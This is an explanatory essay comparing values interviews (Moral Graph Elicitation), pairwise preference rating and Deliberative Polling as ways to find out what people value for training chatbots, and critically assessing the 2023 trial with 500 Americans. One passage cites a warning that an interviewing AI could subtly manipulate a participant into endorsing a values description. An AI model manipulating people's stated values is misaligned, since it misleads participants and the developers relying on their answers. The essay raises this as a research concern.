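# Eliciting values by asking what people attend to when making meaningful choices

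## Three ways to find out what people value

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and recording it in a form others can use. Pollsters and market researchers do this, as do companies that train AI chatbots, because a chatbot that answers millions of people needs some standard for a good answer. In one approach, the values interview, people describe what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. The best-known version, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and combines many such interviews into material for training AI models. The two main rivals to the values interview are pairwise preference rating and Deliberative Polling. In pairwise preference rating, people choose the better of two options. In Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated, people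 give their opinions after they have had a chance to learn about an issue and discuss it.

### One message to a chatbot

In one test scenario from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. Suppose the company behind the chatbot wants Tom, a member of the public, to help it decide what a good reply looks like.

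If the company uses pairwise preference rating, Tom sees two replies side by side. One explains her medical options and how to find a clinic. The other is shorter and suggests that she talk to someone she trusts at her church before deciding anything. Tom picks the church reply, and the company records his choice but not his reason. He may share her faith, or he may have found the clinic reply cold.

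In a values interview, an interviewer (in MGE, a chatbot) asks Tom what he would pay attention to in answering her, and about times when he faced something similar. The company gets a short list of things to look for, which it can apply directly to replies that nobody has written yet. In the MGE trial, participants' items included whether she has more experienced people in her life who could help her get perspective, and whether the reply encourages her to make her own choice without pushing some other agenda.

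Under Deliberative Polling, Tom would probably answer a survey question instead of judging replies. The question might be whether chatbots should give advice about abortion or stick to information. He would answer it again after reading a balanced briefing, discussing the issue in a small group and questioning experts. The company would get both his answers, along with those of a few hundred other people from a random sample.

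These records differ in what Tom has to produce and how much he thinks beforehand. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) classifies both ordinary and deliberative polls as collecting opinions on constrained options, with instinctive opinions in ordinary polls and reflective ones in deliberative polls. Pairwise rating belongs with ordinary polls in this scheme, while in a values interview Tom reflects without being given fixed options. A company could therefore combine the methods by briefing Tom, letting him argue with other people for a weekend, and only then showing him the two replies.

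### Preferences, goals, rules, slogans and values

If the company asks Tom to explain himself, he might give any of five different kinds of answer. People loosely call all five "values", and much of the dispute between the methods is about whether distinguishing them matters.

| Kind of answer | In plain words | What Tom might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | The church reply is better than the clinic reply |
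| Goal | A result that someone wants to bring about | She talks to her parents before she decides |
| Rule | An instruction to follow whatever the details | Always refer such questions to a religious leader |
| Slogan | A stock phrase that takes a side in a political dispute | "Abortion is murder" |
| Value | Something a person looks for when choosing, because looking for it is part of living well as they see it | Whether someone older who knows her could help her get perspective |

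Klingefjord and colleagues want AI models to follow values because values are supposed to be what people really care about. They point out that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options; Tom might drop both of the replies he saw if he were shown a third. Goals are often ways to get something else. Tom wants the girl to talk to her parents because he assumes they will support her, and he wouldn't want it if they would throw her out. His rule has the same weakness, since the religious leader may be the person pressuring her. The slogan puts Tom on one side of a political fight and gives a chatbot very little help in writing to her.

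Not everything a person looks for in a choice counts as a value, either. Saturday opening hours might settle which clinic the girl visits, but she doesn't value them for their own sake. The exact definition behind MGE includes only attentional policies (the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice) that are more than a means to an end. Single words such as "freedom" or "tradition" are too vague, because two people who both value honesty may look for different things when they try to be honest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) makes a similar point about truthfulness, which sounds like common ground but covers conflicting definitions.

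Alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with what people want or value, has often skipped this sorting. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers from the field, researchers mostly leave "values" undefined but still treat them as measurable, usually through preferences. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) more carefully treats preference judgements as evidence about values, but not as a substitute for them. Tom's vote for the church reply is some evidence that he cares about the girl having support, and also some evidence that he likes short replies.

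### Why AI developers need to know

The chatbot has to respond to the girl's message somehow, and its default behaviour affects everyone who sends a similar one. It can't simply do what the girl wants, because she is asking what to do. Developers already write guidance for such subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer political opinions. That still leaves much open, such as whether to list the arguments on both sides or ask the girl what she believes, which would lead to very different conversations.

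OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company asked members of the public to rank AI replies and explain their rankings, then used the answers to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

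Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish three steps in getting from what Tom values to a trained model: eliciting what individual people value, reconciling their answers into an alignment target, and training the model on that target. An alignment target is a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective for training an AI model. Pairwise rating has established methods for all three steps. MGE covers the first two. After the interviews, participants judge which values are wiser in which contexts, and their majority judgements link the values into a network called the moral graph. MGE's designers left training for later work. Deliberative Polling yields opinions before and after discussion, which a developer would still have to translate into training material.

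The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's judgements about which replies are better and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters don't have to explain their judgements, so the reward model can pick up their reasons only from patterns across many judgements. A variant, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs of replies. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, alongside training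 on example answers and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### What would count as success

Researchers can test any of these methods in several ways. Retest stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. For example, researchers could show Tom the two replies next month and see whether he still picks the church reply. Predictive validity is how well his recorded answer predicts his choices in cases that weren't used to elicit it, such as a message from a Muslim student with the same dilemma. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fits a model to people's comparisons of transplant outcomes, then checks it against comparisons left out of the fitting.

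A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or presentation when its substance stays the same. For example, Tom might vote differently when the girl writes "end my pregnancy" instead of "get an abortion". An interviewer effect is a change caused by who or what asks the questions, follows up and summarises the answers. A chatbot can cause one when it writes the summary of Tom's values, and a moderator can also influence a group discussion. Participants' endorsement is whether they say that the result represents them. Klingefjord and colleagues measured it by asking participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

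A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Tom may have repeated "abortion is murder" for twenty years, and he will repeat it next month, so his answer is stable. But when his sister came to him for advice, he may have thought mostly about how scared she was, so a stable answer can still predict nothing. Instability limits how accurate predictions can be. If Tom picks the church reply nine times in ten, each time independently of the last, any two of his votes will match 82% of the time, and no record of his values can predict a given vote with more than 90% accuracy.

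Endorsement is the easiest of the tests to misread. People may approve of a description because it flatters them, or because a friendly interviewer phrased it well. They may also reject an accurate one. If reply length alone predicted most of Tom's votes, he would surely still deny that brevity is what he values in a conversation about abortion. *AI and My Values* (2026) ran into this difficulty when an AI's portrait of a person differed from that person's own account, and asked participants whether such gaps came from blind spots in their self-knowledge or from the AI's limitations. Comparing the portrait with the self-report can't settle that, but watching what the person goes on to choose might.

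These tests don't suit deliberation well. Deliberation is partly meant to let people change their minds, so a shift after discussion doesn't count against it as a random flip would. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the goal of deliberation as revealing what a representative small-scale version of the public would think about an issue given the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Most of the public never gets that time, so their ordinary choices can't confirm or refute the result. Repeating the exercise with a new sample would be a fairer check.

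### Who defends what

The case for values interviews comes mainly from the Meaning Alignment Institute and its collaborators. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that a ranking alone offers no way to separate them. It criticizes loosely written principles almost as strongly, because they leave open what a value is and how one value bears on another. It proposes instead "thick models of value", structured descriptions meant to distinguish lasting values from passing wants. Attentional policies are one example. The paper concedes that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

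Companies already use pairwise rating, so it needs less advocacy. A good argument for it comes from Lambert, who explains that RLHF is useful because people often can't put their preferences into words. Tom can vote for the reply he recognises as better even if he can't say what makes it better, which an interview would require. The transplant researchers refine the method by asking people to compare the outcomes of allocating hearts rather than individual allocation decisions, so that people choose the ends and an algorithm works out the means. If that works, comparisons can reveal more about people's values than critics of the method think.

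Fishkin and his colleagues object that the other two methods rely on what people already happen to know. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says that ordinary citizens have little reason to study public issues or confront trade-offs, so conventional polls pick up surface impressions. Tom's vote and interview would both draw on whatever he happened to know that day.

Some researchers at OpenAI work between these positions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had people rank replies, then rate criteria for a good reply and, if they wished, write their own. They tested the criteria against new rankings. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that its participants judged replies without weighing trade-offs between principles. It said improvement would take deeper elicitation and more time for deliberation, which partly supports both alternatives to a plain vote.

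Four questions divide the camps:

- Does the method reveal what guides a person's choices, or only what the person clicks on or likes to say?
- Does the person give the same answer on another day, and if not, have they learned something or merely wavered?
- How much of the answer comes from the interviewer, the moderator or whoever wrote the options?
- How many people's answers can the method combine before the result stops being useful?

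Combining many people's answers while keeping their reasons is difficult. Votes are easy to add up in any number, but the total doesn't show why people voted as they did. Interviews record people's reasons, but somebody then has to decide when two people's reasons are the same.

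## Values as what a person attends to in a meaningful choice

To tell whether two people share a value, you need a definition that makes values comparable. MGE's definition combines the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of how people judge their own desires with a theory of how people search through options.

### Weak and strong evaluation

Taylor's *What is human agency?* (1985) starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Taylor added that people assess their desires in two ways. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates them with someone on a beach. Choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream, she takes whichever she feels like, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. If she then sees a child drowning, she drops the ice cream because saving a life is worthier,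 and she would think badly of herself if she felt otherwise. This is strong evaluation, in which she judges options as higher or lower, or noble or base, rather than only by which one she wants more.

A strong evaluation is different from a strong desire. As Laitinen points out in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, people can have very strong desires that they disapprove of. A strong evaluation may concern beauty instead of morality, and the person may never have put it into words. Taylor thinks she may also be mistaken, because the worth of a thing doesn't depend on anyone's wanting it. Meijer reports that Taylor came to regret the word "evaluation", which suggests that people create their values by choosing them.

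Following Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You look for one that is open and allows the intimacy you value in a friendship. Both criteria rule out some restaurants, but only intimacy concerns something you want to honour or cherish, so only intimacy counts as a value.

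This definition leaves out Taylor's claim that strong evaluations can be right or wrong. It requires only that the person see the criterion as mattering beyond the practical side of the choice. That makes interviewing much easier, since the interviewer doesn't have to judge what is really good, but it also allows some odd values. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that even on Taylor's account, someone convinced that her fashion sense or social class is superior might count as a strong evaluator. Meijer accepts that the category is wide but replies that it covers only goods people ought to desire, even if they don't. MGE's designers can't use that reply. If someone sincerely believes that noticing other people's shoes is part of living well, she has a value by their definition, and only other participants can object, when they judge which values are wiser.

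Small values also pose a problem. One of Taylor's examples of weak evaluation is the choice between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. Laitinen argues that exhilaration and relaxation are worth something whether or not the tourist wants them, though they aren't central to who she is. If so, values and mere likings differ partly in degree. Good bread, for example, is harder to classify than opening hours or intimacy. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction is a bit vague and don't try to defend it.

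### From criteria to attention

To explain how an interviewer can find the criteria that make up a person's values, Klingefjord and colleagues turn to theories of sequential search, which draw on work by Herbert Simon and the psychologist James Gibson. In sequential search, a person makes a series of smaller decisions, keeping or dropping options as she goes. This differs from the textbook picture of choice, in which she ranks a complete list of options.

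One way to find out how someone made a choice is to ask what they paid attention to. Suppose you and a friend are walking down a street looking for a restaurant. You pass the first one because it is closed and the second because the music is too loud to talk over. At the third you see a quiet corner table, and you go in. You paid attention to whether each place was open, how noisy it was and where you could sit, and you chose by those criteria without ranking all the restaurants in town.

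Attention also determines which options a person has. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021), Joe Edelman, one of MGE's designers, gives the example of making a witty remark to colleagues. When he speaks, he picks that remark over silence or his second-best quip. But he has quips to choose from only because he had already decided to direct his attention to finding them. He thinks the earlier decision reveals more about him than the later one, and a record of only his preferred quip would omit it.

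Klingefjord and colleagues turn this into four definitions:

- An attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- A constitutive attentional policy is an attentional policy that is not merely instrumental to the choice, because the person considers attending to it part of living well.
- A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice.
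- A meaningful choice is one in which constitutive attentional policies play a major role. The person sees it as bearing on her character or identity, and the options seem higher or lower, not only more or less useful.

"Constitutive" here means being part of something rather than causing it. A working oven helps cause a good dinner with a friend, while intimacy, if you value it, is part of what a good dinner with a friend is.

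Klingefjord and colleagues use three values cards to show how much the word "honesty" can cover. A values card is a short record of one value, with a title, a summary and a list of attentional policies. All three cards could belong to people who say they value honesty.

| Title of the card | Some of what the person attends to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts that come from the limits of her methods; the difference between fact and speculation |
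| Honest Exchange | Precise phrasings; openings for the other person to share what they know |
| Embodied Authenticity | Sensations of openness or constriction as she speaks; chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky |

Suppose a friend asks each of these people whether her novel is any good. The first says she has read it only once and doesn't know the genre. The second worries that "uneven" will sound like "bad", so she explains which chapters she means and asks what the friend was trying to do. The third notices herself tensing up as she starts to say she loved it, and admits she was bored. A survey would record that all three value honesty, although the friend got three different answers. When Klingefjord presented the work in 2024, he told his audience they could ignore the title and description on a card because the attentional policies are the important part.

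### How Edelman arrived at the definition

Edelman had been working towards this idea for some years. In a draft from June 2021, he separates two things that people call values. "Social visions" are ideas about what is right for everyone or for a group, such as how a father should behave. "Meaning nuggets" are things that feel right and meaningful when you do them, such as being vulnerable or creative. The later sense of "values" includes only meaning nuggets.

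*Two Things Oft Called Values*, an undated early draft from his online textbook (Values-Based Data Science & Design), defines a policy as something a person does regularly, or in a certain context, without weighing the costs and benefits each time. Taking out the trash on Tuesdays is an ordinary policy, and looking for kind words when giving feedback is an attentional one.

The same draft describes someone who has been hiding something from a friend. On Monday he tells the truth because keeping the secret distresses him. The relationship becomes closer, he finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. By Tuesday he has decided, for no single reason, to be honest in all his relationships. Edelman says that honesty had a focused purpose on Monday and diffuse benefits on Tuesday, which the man no longer keeps track of. He calls the result a "diffusely-beneficial"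 attentional policy. He prefers this to the more natural description, that honesty changed from an instrumental value to an intrinsic one, because he doubts that anyone can systematically separate the two kinds.

This is a more practical test than asking what is intrinsically good, because an interviewer can hear whether someone gives one reason or many, and can ask whether she would stop if a particular benefit disappeared. But *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (draft, August 2021) focuses instead on the contrast between instrumental and constitutive judgements, and treats diffuse reasons as one sign of a constitutive judgement. Edelman adds other signs, such as whether she would happily automate the activity or let a clone do it for her, and whether she keeps checking that it is working. A driver who watches the road to avoid a crash would gladly hand over the job, but someone who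 opens up to her friends because she thinks that is part of friendship wouldn't send a clone to confide in them. Edelman says he has found that these signs almost always coincide, though he gives no figures.

The 2024 definition still depends on the phrase "not merely instrumental", so the difficulty Edelman himself had raised remains. The clone question settles the clear cases without a general theory of intrinsic worth, but it doesn't settle every case. A tired father might gladly let a clone take the three o'clock feed and still think that looking after his baby is part of being a good parent. In cases like this, the interviewer has to use judgement.

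### The argument, and its first two premises

Put together, the case for asking about attention has four premises:

1. People's choices express their values.
2. Their values direct what they pay attention to when they choose.
3. People can describe what they paid attention to.
4. The description is more specific than a slogan, and harder to fake.

The honesty cards are good evidence that the description is more specific. Experiments are needed to test whether people can accurately report what they attend to. Some fairly ordinary cases raise problems for the other claims.

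Edelman insists that many choices don't express the chooser's values. His example is Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way to feed her children. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would ask what else she considered. She should have come across a wide variety of options if she was looking for ways to take responsibility. If she was looking for any job that paid, her list should be narrower, and her choice shows more about her situation than about her values.

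That seems too quick. In a town with one employer, even a very responsible mother will find only one job. To interpret a short list, the interviewer has to know what was available as well as what Janet considered.

The premise is safe when limited to meaningful choices, but only because a meaningful choice is defined as one in which the person's values play a major role. We still have to recognise which choices are meaningful, and a record of what people chose isn't enough to do that. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026), a paper in the mathematical theory of choice, notes that attention alone can account for any observed choices, whatever the person prefers. Suppose you go to the quiet restaurant on 70% of evenings and the loud one on 30%. That record fits exactly if you usually prefer quiet, but it also fits exactly if you noticed only the quiet restaurant on 70% of evenings and only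 the loud one on the other 30%, and so never compared them.

This is a good reason to ask people what they attend to, but also to be careful with their answers, because we can't use the same record to confirm them without further assumptions about how attention works.

Values direct a person's attention only some of the time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on psychological research to argue that a person may hold many values but be unable to retrieve them all for a given judgement. This is more likely when nobody will hold her accountable or when the decision doesn't call for much thought. For example, someone can care about fairness and still split a bill without thinking about it. Values interviews partly avoid this problem by asking about choices that mattered, which people have usually thought about. But the interviews may then be a poor guide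 to how the same person behaves in everyday choices.

### Fear, habit, duty and untried ideals

Fear directs attention at least as well as values do. Edelman mentions someone who is careful with her words at work because her boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. Her carefulness fails his tests for a value, since she would stop if her speech didn't affect whether she kept her job. A harder case is a woman who grew up with a violent father and still scans every room for signs of anger. She may have come to see this alertness as part of being a caring person, and she wouldn't hand it to a clone. By the definition it is a value, even if it started as self-defence. The best reply is that a policy's origin doesn't settle whether it is worth keeping, and that people can reconsider. Edelman accepts that constitutive judgements can be mistaken. An interview records the judgement she makes now,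 which might change after a few years of therapy.

Habit creates the opposite problem, because people can stop attending to a value once they live by it easily. *Two Things Oft Called Values* describes Carla, who is so good at being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it. If an interviewer asks what she attends to, she may not mention vulnerability. Laitinen likewise observes that a person's "second nature", character acquired through practice, needs little attention once it has formed. Edelman replies that for every Carla there will be someone else for whom vulnerability still takes effort, so interviews across a population will reveal the value.

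That works for cataloguing human values but not for learning what guides Carla. It also suggests that interviews will tend to miss the values people have mastered best. An interviewer could do better by asking Carla about a time when the habit failed, perhaps with a new group of friends, because she would have had to pay attention then.

Duties and prohibitions are harder to fit into the theory. Someone who would never read her partner's messages doesn't see reading them as an option when his phone is on the table, so she doesn't weigh trust against curiosity. A defender of the theory can say that the prohibition shaped her choice earlier, when she was forming her set of options, much as Edelman's search for quips shaped his. But Edelman could describe traces of the quips, and she can't report an option that never occurred to her. So when a participant offers a rule, the MGE interviewer can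 ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. She might answer that she looks for ways to let her partner have a life of his own, and that could go on a card.

If a duty binds her only when it serves that good, it isn't the duty she started with. Laitinen borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, in which I keep my word even though I may have lost all inclination to do so when the time comes. The fact that I promised may be the only thing in the situation that draws my attention towards keeping it. Experiments with moral dilemmas also give some reason to think that rules have an influence of their own. According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, people's responses reflect sensitivity to moral norms as well as to consequences.

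The best answer is probably to stop using values cards for this purpose. In their later work, Edelman and colleagues treat norms, meaning shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour, separately from values. They suggest that a norm may differ from other rules because a community accepts it, or because it makes cooperation possible. On that view, a developer needs to collect both norms and values, and a set of values cards is incomplete by design. The promise example still poses some difficulty, because a person can feel bound by a vow that no community knows about.

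A person can also hold values she has never acted on. Laitinen says a person's identity includes an "ideal self", made up of values and goals she wishes she could live by. Someone may admire courage all her life without ever facing danger. *Two Things Oft Called Values* gives the example of Brenda, who watches a bird over her morning tea and suddenly feels that she and the bird share a great project, exploring what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but doesn't know how to repeat it, so she can't make a policy of it.

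Edelman replies that people like Brenda will learn to live by such experiences over time. He also has a principled reason for leaving them out until then. Nobody can attend to everything, so a policy that someone actually follows has kept her attention when others did not. She may find, for example, that she can't be endlessly compassionate through a working day with two small children. This is a reasonable argument for giving more weight to tested values, but it is less fair to people who never had the chance to test theirs. A woman whose family made all her decisions may know very well what she would look for if she could choose.

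### How hard is it to fake a value?

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that values, as they define them, are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate", because a person has to live by a value regularly to know what it involves paying attention to. For example, it is easier to repeat "abortion is murder" after a rousing speech than to say what you looked for when a frightened friend asked for your advice.

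Edelman proposes follow-up questions that make it even harder to make up a value. Someone who claims to have a policy of vulnerability should be able to recall recent opportunities for it, including some she passed up. Asking about missed opportunities is clever because a person who was making up a value would probably prepare only successes. She should also know where the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable when he is giving directions to a stranger.

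But people can describe a great deal that they have never done. A novelist can write convincingly about what a surgeon notices, and a participant using a chatbot can produce a fluent list of attentional policies in seconds. Klingefjord and colleagues limit their claim to well-meaning participants, such as people who have picked up a slogan about an issue they haven't thought much about, and say that malicious ones will require other measures. The claim is plausible for well-meaning participants, because they aren't trying to deceive anyone and may just need a question about their own lives. Asking about their lives therefore protects against borrowed opinions more than against faking.

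MGE's interview also weakens the protection when a participant can't think of a time she lived by a value. The chatbot can then ask about someone she admires and what that person would pay attention to. This is a sensible way to reach ideals that people haven't had the chance to act on. But it lets her describe a value she has never practised, and practice was the reason for thinking that descriptions are hard to make up.

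Edelman wrote in 2021 that information about values is much harder to verify than a record of choices, and that he wasn't sure anyone could overcome this. In a simple, direct test, researchers could ask half of a group to describe a value they live by and the other half to invent one, then see whether interviewers using Edelman's follow-up questions can tell the real values from the invented ones.

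## The chatbot interview and its trial with 500 Americans

MGE uses a chatbot to ask Edelman's follow-up questions because human interviewers are expensive. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute tested the chatbot on 500 Americans, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI funded the trial, which is still the main evidence on whether people who have never heard of attentional policies can produce values cards.

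### From first answer to finished card

The participant picks one of several messages that a user might send to ChatGPT, such as the one from the Christian girl. The chatbot asks for help deciding how ChatGPT should respond and what it should consider. People aren't used to describing their values as things they attend to, and Klingefjord and colleagues found that they usually reply with goals, norms, rules or slogans. The chatbot has to move from these replies to what the person attends to, and its instructions give it four lines of questioning that it can combine.

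The interviewing chatbot usually starts by asking about similar choices in the person's own life. If Tom says ChatGPT should be supportive, the interviewing chatbot asks what he pays attention to when he tries to be supportive himself.

If he offers a rule or a slogan, the chatbot can ask about the good behind it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, gives the example of a participant who wants the girl to talk to a local religious leader. His reason may be that she should have wise mentors in her life who can advise her well. (DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the Institute's earlier name for the process.)

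If Tom can't answer, the chatbot can ask for a story about a time when he lived by this value or a similar one. He might remember his sister coming to him for advice, and how he watched for signs that she was scared. If no story comes to mind, the chatbot can ask what one of his role models would pay attention to. A card can therefore be based on what Tom has done or on what he imagines someone else doing, and readers of the finished card can't tell which.

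Once the chatbot has a list of attentional policies, it is instructed to check that none are merely instrumental for Tom. This should remove items like whether a clinic is open on Saturdays. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot also double-checks that it hasn't planted a value in someone's mind or settled for one that just sounds good. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how often the check removed anything, so it is hard to know how strictly GPT-4 followed its instructions.

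A separate prompt then turns the list into a card, which Tom can edit until he is satisfied. The cards are written as guidance for ChatGPT. One from the trial, "Igniting Curiosity", is about sparking genuine curiosity in the user. Its attentional policies include opportunities to guide the user towards their passions and moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, although a chatbot that reads typed messages can't see the user's eyes.

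That policy shows a weakness in the procedure, which treats what Tom attends to in his own life as advice for a machine in a different position. Tom could notice his sister's fear partly because he had known her all his life. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that an AI system's ideal role in therapy, for example, may differ from a human therapist's.

### When two cards count as one

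Before Tom sees his card, the software checks whether someone else has already made the same one. It keeps a pool of shared cards, which starts empty. It converts the attentional policies on Tom's draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the nearest cards in the pool. It ignores the titles and summaries. A language model then decides whether any of those cards records the same value. It can merge two cards only if all of these conditions hold:

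- Someone told to follow one card's attentional policies would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other's.
- A person who made one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are roughly equally detailed.
- The people who made the cards would see any remaining difference as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

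If the model finds a match, Tom sees the existing card and says how well it represents what he cares about. Otherwise, his own card goes into the pool.

The rule was looser before the trial. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, two values with different wording counted as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. But people can make the same choice while attending to different things. Two people might find the same quiet restaurant, one by listening for noise and the other by looking for a corner table. The later rule treats these as different values, which fits MGE's definition of a value better.

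When the researchers asked participants about the merged cards after the process, 95% felt well represented by them. Klingefjord and colleagues believe further adjustments could raise this to 99%. The result is good evidence that the software rarely gave people a card they would reject. It doesn't show how often the software failed to merge cards that it should have, because participants judged only the merges that happened. It may also miss some of what was lost in merging. If the software found a match at once, Tom never saw the draft made from his own words, so he could approve the shared card without knowing what it left out.

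### The trial

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages that the researchers had picked for being divisive. One was the girl's message. Another came from a parent whose ten-year-old son spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework. The third was a question about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

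The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the interview and two further tasks, choosing among other people's cards and judging which values were wiser. The interview is also cheap compared with other interviews, as GPT-4 processed about 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person.

In the interview, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". This was an achievement for a chatbot in 2023, and it answers the worry that ordinary people would find the questions too strange. The result is weaker evidence that the cards are accurate, because a language model can write a card for almost anyone who keeps answering. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that people don't always have a value behind a rule, and reports that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to them. Tom might sincerely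 approve of a card like that even though it has nothing to do with why he holds his rule.

After merging, 85 distinct values remained, an average of nearly six people per value if each person who finished the interview made one card. In 60 of the abortion conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Those conversations alone produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them.

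### What people thought of their cards

In a survey at the end, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted the top two points as agreement. Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did. 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking.

The researchers also checked whether people with strong ideological views felt less well represented. A language model rated each participant's first message from 1 to 5 for how ideological it was, based on political slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. The ratings didn't correlate with how well participants thought their values expressed what they cared about.

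This is the most informative of the endorsement results, because the method could easily have failed here. But so many people agreed that the answers varied little, which makes any effect of ideology harder to detect. Ideological participants might also have endorsed their cards because the interview left out whatever is contentious in their views. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes interviewing someone whose stated value is "white supremacy" until the chatbot finds a more relatable motive, such as protecting his community. He may endorse that card wholeheartedly even though it omits whom he wants to protect his community from, which probably guides many of his choices.

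So a card can describe someone accurately and still leave out what matters most for predicting his behavior. Asking him whether the card expresses what he cares about won't reveal the omission.

The conditions of the survey also favoured high scores. Participants had just spent several minutes with a chatbot that expressed interest in them, thanked them for their answers and let them edit the result. One wrote afterwards, "I'm honored to be part of this process." People in that mood are likely to give generous ratings. Editing makes agreement even more likely, since people who revise a card until they are happy with it have already approved it once. And a single question covered the values people had "submitted and voted for", so a participant who liked the cards she voted for could agree even if her own was slightly off.

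In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues warn that when a long conversation with an AI produces a text about someone's values, there is no clear way to tell whether the person is satisfied with it because the AI elicited their values successfully or because it subtly manipulated them. They make this criticism of methods that record values as free text, but it also applies to their own interview, because GPT-4 drafts the card and the participant only has to accept it.

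The trial also had no baseline for how many participants would have said that a stranger's card represented them. People readily accept flattering, general descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A result of 89.1% would be poor if 80% would have accepted a stranger's card, but excellent if only 30% would have. *AI and My Values* included a control of this kind. Its participants rated answers from several AI personas before they learned which was which. One persona drew on the participant's own chats, another had the opposite values and a third was random. MGE's designers could easily do the same with cards.

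The Meaning Alignment Institute also acknowledged that participants had judged only the process and hadn't used a model trained on the result. It expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disagreed with.

### The comparison with Polis

To find out whether people would be as happy with a simpler method, Klingefjord and colleagues compared MGE with Polis, an online platform for finding statements that a large group can agree on. Organisers post a question with some starter statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and can add their own for others to vote on. The software groups people who vote alike, and the organisers can then pick out statements with support across the groups.

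In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot from the public. Klingefjord and colleagues weren't impressed by the resulting principles, which included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". They doubt that two people who vote for such a statement necessarily share a value, or that a vote for it reflects any particular value.

They ran two Polis deliberations, each with 300 people representative of the US. One repeated Anthropic's exercise, which asked people to help pick rules for a chatbot, and used the first 25 of Anthropic's starter statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion, and used 25 initial responses from the values interviews as starter statements. MGE scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question, including those about whether people trusted the process.

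The second deliberation is the fairer comparison because its participants considered the same message as many of the people in the interviews. But they voted on other people's unedited first answers, while MGE participants saw finished cards. They also had no interviewer, whereas MGE participants each got a private conversation, a card of their own and stories about how someone might come to see things differently. Any of these might have raised MGE participants' opinion of the process, whether or not the questions about attention helped. The survey also favoured MGE, since everyone who finishes an interview has submitted something, while people can take part in Polis just by voting.

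A better control would keep the friendly chatbot and the polished card, but ask half the participants about what they attend to and the other half about their opinions. If both groups were equally satisfied, their satisfaction would be due to the conversation rather than the theory of values behind it.

Doing better than Polis is also little evidence of how the values interview compares with its main rivals. Polis participants get none of the preparation that Deliberative Polling provides. And nobody in the trial rated pairs of replies, which is the usual method, so an AI developer can't use the results to decide whether to switch. To find out, researchers could interview some people for 15 minutes and have others rate pairs of replies for 15 minutes, then test whether the interviews or the ratings better predict the replies each person would choose in new conversations.

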